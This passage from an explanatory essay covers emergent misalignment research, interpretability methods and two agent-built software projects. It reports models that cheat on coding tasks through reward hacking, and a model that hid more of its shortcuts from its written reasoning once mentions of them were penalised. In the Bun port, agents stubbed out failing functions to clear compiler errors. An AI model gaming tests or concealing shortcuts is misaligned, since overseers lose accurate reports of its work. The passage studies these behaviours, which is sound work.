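It is hard to say how much this adds to maintenance costs. Ferreira (2025), in *A Metrics-Oriented Architectural Model to Characterize Complexity on Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, cites a survey that attributes the poor modularity of machine learning systems to the close connection between the data and the model. Ferreira also cites a study of 11 practitioners, some of whom said that the work needed skills held only by "high priests" and that debugging was like voodoo. But Ferreira found little research that measures the complexity of such systems. The claim that they are expensive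 to maintain therefore rests largely on what engineers report.

### Training a model on insecure code

Controlled experiments give better evidence about side effects. The best-known line of work began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on a narrow set of examples. These were about 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw.

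The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means that the model's behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended.

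*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls in the experiment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. This suggests that flawed code alone was not enough, and that the cause was something the examples implied about the model's intentions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that other kinds of bad training data had a stronger effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice how to make money quickly, it first suggested robbing a bank. They got a similar effect in another model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers without showing it examples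 of them.

Their explanation is a form of entanglement. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the pattern for a malicious character, because that pattern makes insecure code more likely, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. Wang and colleagues found such a pattern inside GPT-4o. Strengthening it artificially in the ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar patterns in four other models to web pages about villains and domination.

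### How general the effect is

Later experiments disagree about which models are vulnerable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but only two very large models out of 12 openly available ones showed it consistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code made all four of its models less aligned, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the older Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code causes misalignment only in the versions specialised for programming.

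The training data may not need to be malicious either. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences. They counted 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological ones. An earlier study of training on deliberately bad code had found 4%. So a misalignment rate of a few per cent may be a side effect of unusual fine-tuning in general, and doesn't show that a model has learned to be malicious.

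Domingues and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of data and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 sets they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these barely changed. They measured each change as

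(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 20% bad answers to 60% therefore scores 0.5, because it has moved halfway from its starting rate to 100%. Average scores across all the data sets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size didn't predict the score, though the two newest models changed least. The scores are less certain because each combination had only one training run and other AI models graded the answers. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes.

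The models trained on insecure code averaged 0% misaligned answers on the field's usual test, a set of eight open-ended questions, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. A developer who ran only those questions would have seen no sign of side effects from the fine-tuning, much as OpenAI saw no sign of flattery in its tests.

*SoK* (2025) fine-tuned two models on text unrelated to code and found that they then wrote code with more security holes. The code worked as well as before, or better, so tests that checked only whether programs ran correctly would have missed the change.

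These researchers all chose their training data to study side effects. A developer may also cause side effects by accident, through *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes work at Anthropic in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training and then misbehaved in unrelated situations.

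### Repairs, and repairs that only hide the fault

A small set of examples may restore many behaviours at once, just as another can spoil them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming. Neither repair required finding the responsible weights or writing a separate correction for each kind of bad answer. Brooks, by contrast, expected many repairs to hand-written programs to introduce new defects.

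However, the repair was incomplete. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that such quick recoveries are real. They put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training and found that the rapid improvement largely disappeared once they allowed for differences in answer length.

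A repair can also confine a fault to conditions that the standard test doesn't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, harmless answers. The models looked fine on the usual questions, even when insecure code made up a large share of the data. When the researchers added a system prompt about coding, misaligned answers came back, and they were more common in models trained on more insecure code. The pattern was the same in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

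*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

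### Changes that stay local

"Changing anything changes everything" is too strong a description of today's models. Ten of the 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* did not consistently become misaligned after training on insecure code. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of bad answers went from 13.5% to 13.7%. They suspect the rate barely changed partly because their method trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In this model, the add-on reached the parts that combine information from different words in only 16 of the 64 layers.

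Researchers can also change a single fact in a trained model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a few weights in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, with little effect on its output about other landmarks. But Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that after edits like this, models often failed to update other facts that followed from the new one. In Cyc, by contrast, a changed fact affects every later inference that uses it.

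Developers can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. OpenAI first responded to the flattery by rewriting the system prompt, which is text that anyone can read. Because it had kept the old weights, it could also undo every effect of the update at once, including any that nobody had noticed, just as programmers can restore an old version of their code.

Hand-written systems also have hidden connections, and by Lehman's law they tend to become more disordered as they age. The programmer Joel Spolsky describes a bug in the game SimCity, which kept using memory after giving it back to the system. This happened to work under DOS, Microsoft's older operating system, but it would have crashed the game under Windows 95. The interface between Windows and its programs didn't guarantee that this would work, so no one relying on the official documentation would have known that a change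 to memory management could break SimCity.

Microsoft's programmers followed SimCity's instructions one at a time until they found the bug. They then added code to Windows that checked whether the game was running and, if so, managed memory differently. The fix was ugly, but they knew what had gone wrong and could confine the change to one game. OpenAI could not remove only the flattery, so it rolled back the whole update, along with any improvements it contained.

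Trained models are therefore easier to change than hand-written programs, but harder to check afterwards. Developers can alter thousands of behaviours with new examples or a new reward signal, without having to understand how those behaviours work. In a well-divided hand-written program, though, programmers can see from the interfaces where a change could have effects, so they know roughly what to retest. A change to a trained model could have effects anywhere, so its developers have to repeat all their tests after every update, and those tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

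Whether the total burden is larger depends on how good those tests are. Stockfish's developers can replace their network whenever they like, because a few thousand games will show whether the new one plays better. OpenAI had no comparable test for the quality of a conversation, and it recognised the flattery only after releasing the update to ChatGPT's users.

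## How far trained networks can be explained, from modular addition to Claude

If OpenAI's engineers had known in detail how GPT-4o produced its answers, they might have predicted the flattery, or removed it without undoing the rest of the update. Interpretability researchers try to work out these details after training, and have come closest with very small networks that do arithmetic.

### A network that adds by turning a circle

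In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The count starts again at 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

It does this by turning numbers into positions on a circle. If each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°, then 50 lands at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°, leaving out complete turns. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same position as 38.2°, where 17 lands. The numbers start again at 0 after 112 because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns.

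The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It uses a formula from school trigonometry instead:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 50 and 80, this gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. A similar formula gives the sine. The last layer then scores every possible answer. If z is the angle of a candidate answer, its score is

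cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

This score is 1 for the correct answer, 17, and lower for every other number. But 25 scores 0.998 on this circle, because it is eight steps from 17 and eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn. The network therefore uses five circles with different step sizes (14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn) and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 only 1.4.

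Nobody designed this method. Nanda and colleagues discovered it by noticing wave patterns in the weights, working out what they could be for, and testing the idea by altering the network. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with the formulas they had found, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five step sizes from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%, so the parts that the explanation left out were mostly harmful.

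The network first memorised its training examples, which took about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, its loss on new pairs stayed flat, but looking inside showed that it was building up the circle method. It then suddenly started getting new pairs right.

The explanation took a lot of manual work and still had a gap. Nanda and colleagues knew what went into and came out of the middle layer, but not how its neurons did the multiplication. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) filled this gap for a related network, which averages the two positions instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, so the network has half the angle it needs and must double it. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve. The rectangles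 add up to roughly the area under the curve, and the formula for this area contains the doubled angle. They confirmed the pattern in another 150 networks.

These two methods solve the same problem, and the training settings partly determine which one a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) lists further differences between networks trained on modular addition, such as how many circles they use. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another, even if both answer every question correctly.

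### Testing an explanation by writing a proof

An explanation of a network can sound convincing and still leave out something important. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing an explanation by using it to prove how accurate the network is. Running a small network on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but this is slow and takes no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the cases, so a better explanation allows a shorter proof.

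The researchers tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network gives every number it reads a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, so 25 gets about 480 times as much weight as 20. It then copies the number with the most weight.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs in 102 ways, some using more of it than others. They measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic a computer needs to carry it out.

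| How the proof works | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Run only inputs with at most three different numbers, and show that the rest follow | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case | 70.2% | 2 million |

Restricting the inputs to three different numbers saves a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. Grouping the small numbers saves only another factor of 16 and loses another 25 points.

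The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y. If y is 1, the parts are 0 and 10, and if y is 2, they are 10 and 0. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least 0. Gross and colleagues used a trick that keeps track of some of the dependence between parts. Without it, their guarantee would have been 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

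Gross and colleagues found no such trick for their main obstacle, the build-up of small errors. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 10 or −10. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100. When they simplified three of the network's tables of weights separately, the largest error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude above the real one, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out. If so, the problem will get worse in networks with more layers.

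Proofs of this kind have helped resolve a disagreement between two groups of researchers, who had given different explanations of networks that learn to combine operations such as shuffles. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both groups had missed, and turned both earlier explanations and their own into proofs. For networks that combine shuffles of five objects, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to run every input. The older explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, even the new explanation leaves a good deal unproved.

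People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to produce them automatically from concepts that a second network has found inside the network being explained. On a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful limits for some individual layers, but for the whole model the errors add up until the proof guarantees nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses tools like those that verify ACAS Xu. For image networks, these tools can prove that a small part of a network agrees with the whole network over a continuous range of inputs.

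### Superposition and features

In the addition network, most neurons worked with a single circle, but a neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. The likely reason is superposition, which lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons.

Two neurons can represent three concepts. Their outputs are the coordinates of a point on a plane, where "horse", "barn" and "rain" have directions 120° apart. If only "horse" is active, the point lies one unit out in the horse direction. It scores 1 along that direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. A ReLU turns the negative scores into 0, so the next layer receives a signal only for "horse". If "horse" and "barn" are both active, the point lies halfway between their directions and each scores only 0.5. This works well when few concepts are active at a time, as in most sentences. But someone who looks at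 a single neuron sees a mixture of all three concepts.

To separate the concepts, researchers train a replacement for part of the model. The replacement learns to reproduce that part's output using many more units, and the training penalises it for using many of them at once. These units, called *features*, often correspond to recognisable things, and researchers label each one from the texts that activate it. In 2025 Anthropic built a replacement with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

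In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to trace the way these features produce an answer. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature adds to or subtracts from the input of later features. They draw the result as an *attribution graph*, with features as points and their contributions as arrows. If three earlier features contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a later one, its total input is 4, and it activates if that exceeds its threshold.

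*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Another path runs directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers turned down the Texas features in the original model and turned up features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model itself uses the step through Texas.

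To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, a method very different from the circles in the small network. But when asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1, as taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and learned to do them separately. Asking a model how it works therefore can't replace examining its internal computation.

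### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying explanations of the model's behavior on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those explanations covered only a small fraction of the model's computation.

Some of the loss comes from the replacement. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add *error nodes*, which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. The graphs also show what information the model moves from one word to another, but not why.

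Making a graph small enough to read loses more information. A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Standard trimming removes about nine tenths of the points and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The trimmed graph can still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

Each short prompt takes a few hours of human work to analyze. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person nearly two working years and yield about 250 satisfying explanations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warned against relying on the method to show that a model is safe. It is useful for finding problems, but a model in which it finds none may still have one in the part it missed.

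Later work has raised a further doubt about the features themselves, because rewording a sentence can change which ones are most active. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording, in small open models from five families. Replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 unchanged on average, depending on the model and the type of replacement. When another AI model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 stayed the same. In one example, a small change in wording made a sentence about growing a pathogen activate features about workplace culture, so someone relying on the feature labels to block dangerous requests would have let it through.

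Some of these changes may be accurate, because the models are sensitive to wording too. In the researchers' tests, changing one word changed the model's predicted next word 21% of the time. To separate this sensitivity from changes introduced by the replacement, Ladner and Althoff calculated a proven limit on how far a replacement can differ from the original layer. For one layer of GPT-2, better training lowered this limit by about 90%, but they could still prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive every rewording allowed for. Their tools handle one layer at a time, and the replacements were generally less faithful in later layers.

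### Two leading teams change direction

By the time this work appeared, some of the most experienced researchers had stopped aiming mainly for a complete explanation. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who had worked out the addition network, and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help with directly, judging its progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said an important influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 can tell when it is being tested.

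Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team once aimed to fully understand how models work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes research that can improve safety within about 18 months.

Lindsey also explains why the work has become more urgent. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer, but newer models can solve more problems without writing down the steps. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Auditors use similar methods to search for hidden goals. None of these tasks requires a complete explanation of the model.

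The *Jacobian lens*, a newer tool, turns the state of a middle layer into a list of words. It uses the effect that small changes in that layer would have on the model's later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. For the question about Dallas, a good lens should show "Texas" before the model has written anything. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the layer's states into groups and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably finds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

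A list of words is much quicker to read than a graph with thousands of arrows, but it can show that "Texas" is present without showing how the model arrived at it or what else depends on it. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor can catch bad behaviour as it happens, but it can't supply Dijkstra's kind of argument about cases nobody has tried.

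### Estimates without a full proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a method between proof and testing. It funded the research on compact proofs, where the main obstacle was having to assume the worst about every error. ARC wants to calculate from a model's weights what the model will probably do, and to accept a good estimate where a proof isn't feasible. One of its researchers describes the programme in a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

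If the inputs to a single ReLU unit follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, averaging its output over 100 random inputs typically gives an estimate that is off by about 0.06. A formula gives the average directly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. ARC extends this idea to networks with several layers by calculating the average, spread and finer details of the numbers in each layer from those in the layer before. For networks with random weights, this method estimates the average output with less computing than random trials need for the same accuracy. ARC conjectures that an equally good method exists for every type of network, and calls this the Matching Sampling Principle.

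The estimate must never depend on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC illustrates this by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. (The number 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three.) Suppose that 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 52%. ARC's kind of estimate starts at 50%, because there is no reason to favour even or odd, and uses the 1,000 results as information about those 1,000 numbers only, so it rises by about two millionths of a percentage point.

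Estimating a model's failure rate from its weights makes sense when the model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. It could also help measure the risk of rare disasters. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a billion trials. An estimate from the weights might give a failure rate even if no failure had occurred. Developers could then train the model to lower that rate.

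Most of this doesn't exist yet. The method works for random weights, but training gives weights structure, such as the simple circles in the addition network. An estimate that ignores this structure may be badly wrong. ARC believes that whenever this happens, somebody could find the reason and feed it into the calculation. But it has not yet fully worked through an interesting case, and according to the account, continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

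Finding the structure in a finished model may also be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could efficiently find the structure by inspecting them. ARC therefore hopes to watch the structure form during training, when it should be easier to recognise.

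ARC's method faces two further problems that have little to do with the weights. It needs a description of the inputs, and people's questions to a chatbot don't follow a bell curve. It also needs an exact mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the account describes as the most neglected part of the programme. At best, the method could remove the need for a complete proof, but it would still need this specification.

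### Does explaining get harder faster than models grow?

Nobody has a formula like COCOMO for the cost of explaining a network. What evidence there is points in different directions.

The number of possible connections between features grows quickly with the length of the text. Anthropic's replacement model has about a hundred active features for each token. A prompt of 10 tokens has about 1,000 active features, which can form about 500,000 pairs, and a text of 1,000 tokens has about 100,000, which can form about 5 billion. Brooks described the same growth in links between programmers. However, most connections between features have little effect, so the work of explaining the network depends on how many of them people can safely ignore.

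A larger model can also be simpler in some respects. The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If the model finds the opposite of "small" in much the same way in English, French and Chinese, researchers need to explain that process only once. But the larger model can do more, so they still have far more to explain in total. The breadth of its subject matter may be a large part of the difficulty.

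An explanation also saves more work as a task grows. If the networks that pick the largest of four numbers had to pick from five, running them on every input would take about 80 times as much work, while the proof that checks only three different numbers at a time would take less than twice as much. The limit in that study was the accuracy the proof could guarantee, which would probably fall in larger networks as errors accumulate.

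Some philosophers think part of the difficulty is permanent. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish *prediction opacity*, not knowing why a finished network gives its answers, from *learning opacity*, not understanding how its weights developed during training. People can have every number from every stage of training and still not understand it, so secrecy is not the only cause of learning opacity.

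Stein and Raidl compare training to complex systems in nature. A slight push can send a ball on the ridge of a roof down either side, and a small difference in the starting weights can likewise lead to a very different network. Each adjustment to the weights also affects the next, and all of them depend on the training data. Changing these properties would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible.

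Stein and Raidl's argument is about learning opacity, which need not prevent people from explaining the trained network. Researchers can explain how the addition network uses its five circles without knowing why training settled on those five. Stein and Raidl also deliberately leave open what counts as understanding. Compact proofs offer one measurable definition, under which someone understands a network to the extent that they can guarantee its behaviour with less work than trying every input. By that standard, researchers understand some tiny networks quite well but do not understand any complete language model at all.

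### Letting AI do the explaining

If people are too slow to explain networks, AI might do it. Programs already label features by summarising the texts that activate them, and Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI could help people make sense of longer graphs. Knowing whether the explanations were right would be harder, particularly if the AI that wrote them is closely related to the model they describe. The two might go wrong in the same places, like Waymo's driving system and its safety layer.

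Kaashoek and Zeldovich solved a similar problem for xv6 by having Rocq check every step that their agents wrote. Compact proofs would allow the same arrangement. Wu and colleagues designed their checking program to work without assuming that the explanation is true. The guarantee therefore holds even if the explanation is false, though it may be weaker. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can be used to evaluate explanations from any other technique. An untrusted AI could therefore suggest thousands of explanations, and a checker could keep the one that gives the strongest proof.

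For language models this is still a plan, because the proofs do not yet guarantee anything about a whole model. Until they do, people can test an AI's explanation by experiment. If the explanation predicts that replacing Texas with California will change "Austin" to "Sacramento", a simple program can make the replacement and check the answer. The program can repeat this for thousands of prompts with little effort. But an explanation may pass every test and still omit the behaviour that matters most. People would also have to decide which behaviours matter, just as they had to check that the "hello world" theorem meant what they wanted.

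### Nobody understands all of Linux either

It would be unfair to hold neural networks to a standard that hand-written software doesn't meet. Reading the 43.2 million lines of Linux at 1,000 lines a day would take about 118 years, and at the recent rate of growth, Linux would gain about 5,500 lines every day.

Interfaces let engineers work on a large system without knowing all of it. For most parts of Linux, somebody understood the code well enough to write it, and its names and comments help the next reader. When something breaks, engineers can follow the program one instruction at a time, as Microsoft's programmers did with SimCity. Every instruction has an exact meaning, even if its purpose is unclear.

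Researchers can follow a neural network one step at a time too, but a single multiplication in Claude has no useful meaning to a person. They first have to find meaningful parts, and nobody wrote those parts or agreed on how they connect. An engineer can usually understand a Linux driver by reading its code. In 2025, a researcher could spend several hours trying to understand one of Claude's answers, with about a one in four chance of reaching a satisfying explanation.

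## A C compiler and the Bun rewrite, written by trained models

Language models can also write ordinary code, made of files, functions and interfaces, which people can read as they would read a Linux driver. Such a program may get harder to change as it grows, as OS/360 did, and it was also written by a model that nobody fully understands.

Two projects from 2026 show how this works in practice. Employees of Anthropic, which sells the models used, wrote both accounts, so they had a reason to present the results favorably. However, outsiders can read the code of both programs.

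### A C compiler in two weeks

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, wrote one for the C language in early 2026. Each agent ran in a loop and picked a new task whenever it finished one. It claimed the task by creating a text file, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made one choose another. No agent was in charge, and none had access to the internet.

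The agents wrote the compiler's 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, and the fees came to just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux for three processor families, as well as several databases and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard C compiler test suites.

Writing 100,000 lines would take people about 465 person-months, according to COCOMO's formula with nominal ratings. That comparison overstates what the agents achieved, because their compiler was not a finished product. The programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC, the standard free C compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The agents' tools for the last steps of building a program were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.

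Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code. In passages quoted in *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he compares it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and calls that remarkable. But several design choices seemed to him to be aimed at passing the tests rather than at the more general solution a person would have built.

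### GCC as a test oracle

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because agents with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. The work was easy to divide at first, since hundreds of small tests were failing and each agent could take a different one.

Compiling Linux was harder to divide among the agents because it is one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

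Carlini solved this by using GCC as a test oracle. The test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the agent recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again until it found the fault.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Linux has 3,000 files and the new compiler miscompiles 30 of them. An agent that compiles everything with the new compiler sees only the first fault that occurs. A random selection of 100 files contains one miscompiled file on average, and different agents will usually get different ones. An agent can isolate a single miscompiled file in about seven steps by repeatedly halving the selection.

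The method depends on modularity, since files from two compilers can work together only because both compilers follow the same conventions for how one piece of code calls another. The method also assumes that each fault lies in a single file, which was not always true, so Carlini had to add a search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. The 3,000 files in the example form about 4.5 million pairs, so the search has to start from a large group that fails and remove files as long as the failure remains.

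The $20,000 did not cover the cost of developing GCC or the test suites used to check the compiler. People have worked on GCC since the 1980s, and others wrote the tests. Someone building a new kind of program has no existing program of that kind to compare it with.

### Where the compiler stopped improving

Towards the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke existing features. Carlini set up automatic checks to keep such changes out of the shared code, but still could not remove several of the compiler's limitations.

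Brooks's formula for repairs to OS/360 helps explain both the benefit and the limit of these checks. Suppose each change has a chance q of breaking something, and tests catch every bad change, so the agent has to try again. The average number of attempts is 1/(1 − q), the same as Brooks's number of repairs, but the program never gets worse in the meantime. When q is 90%, that means ten attempts, or about $100 if each takes one session. Agents can therefore keep going at failure rates that would exhaust a human team. But as q approaches 100%, the number of attempts grows so large that even inexpensive ones cost too much in total.

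The agents never got their compiler to produce a small enough version of one part of the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. That part has to fit into 32 kilobytes, and their compiler's version took up more than 60, so they used GCC to compile it.

The limit depended at least partly on the model. Carlini had given the same project to earlier versions of Claude. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test collections but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. These results don't show whether a later model would remove the limit or run into the same trouble with a larger compiler.

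### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program has finished with it. Releasing memory too early can crash the program, and forgetting to release it wastes memory. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun kept having both problems, and that Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner did much of the rewrite with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

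Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then had agents determine how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. They kept the old design, so the new code matched the old closely.

For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it and a fourth corrected it. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later. Rust freed the connection's memory as soon as the request had gone out, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught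 the mistake.

The complete first draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and some agents removed errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours.

The agents then worked through Bun's test suite. The suite was written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. On one Linux system it ran about 60,000 tests, with nearly 1.4 million *assertions* (individual checks that a result is correct). Sumner accepted the port when every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

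The port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features, so Bun's team would never have done it by hand.

### A check that disappeared

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. The new version had also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. For example, in a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one used 0.6. The two totals don't fully measure the port's effect on bugs, because users may find more regressions and some of the 128 fixes came from work after the port.

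Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One of them, in simplified form, was:

```
Zig:    assert(add(file) == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(add(file) == expected)
```

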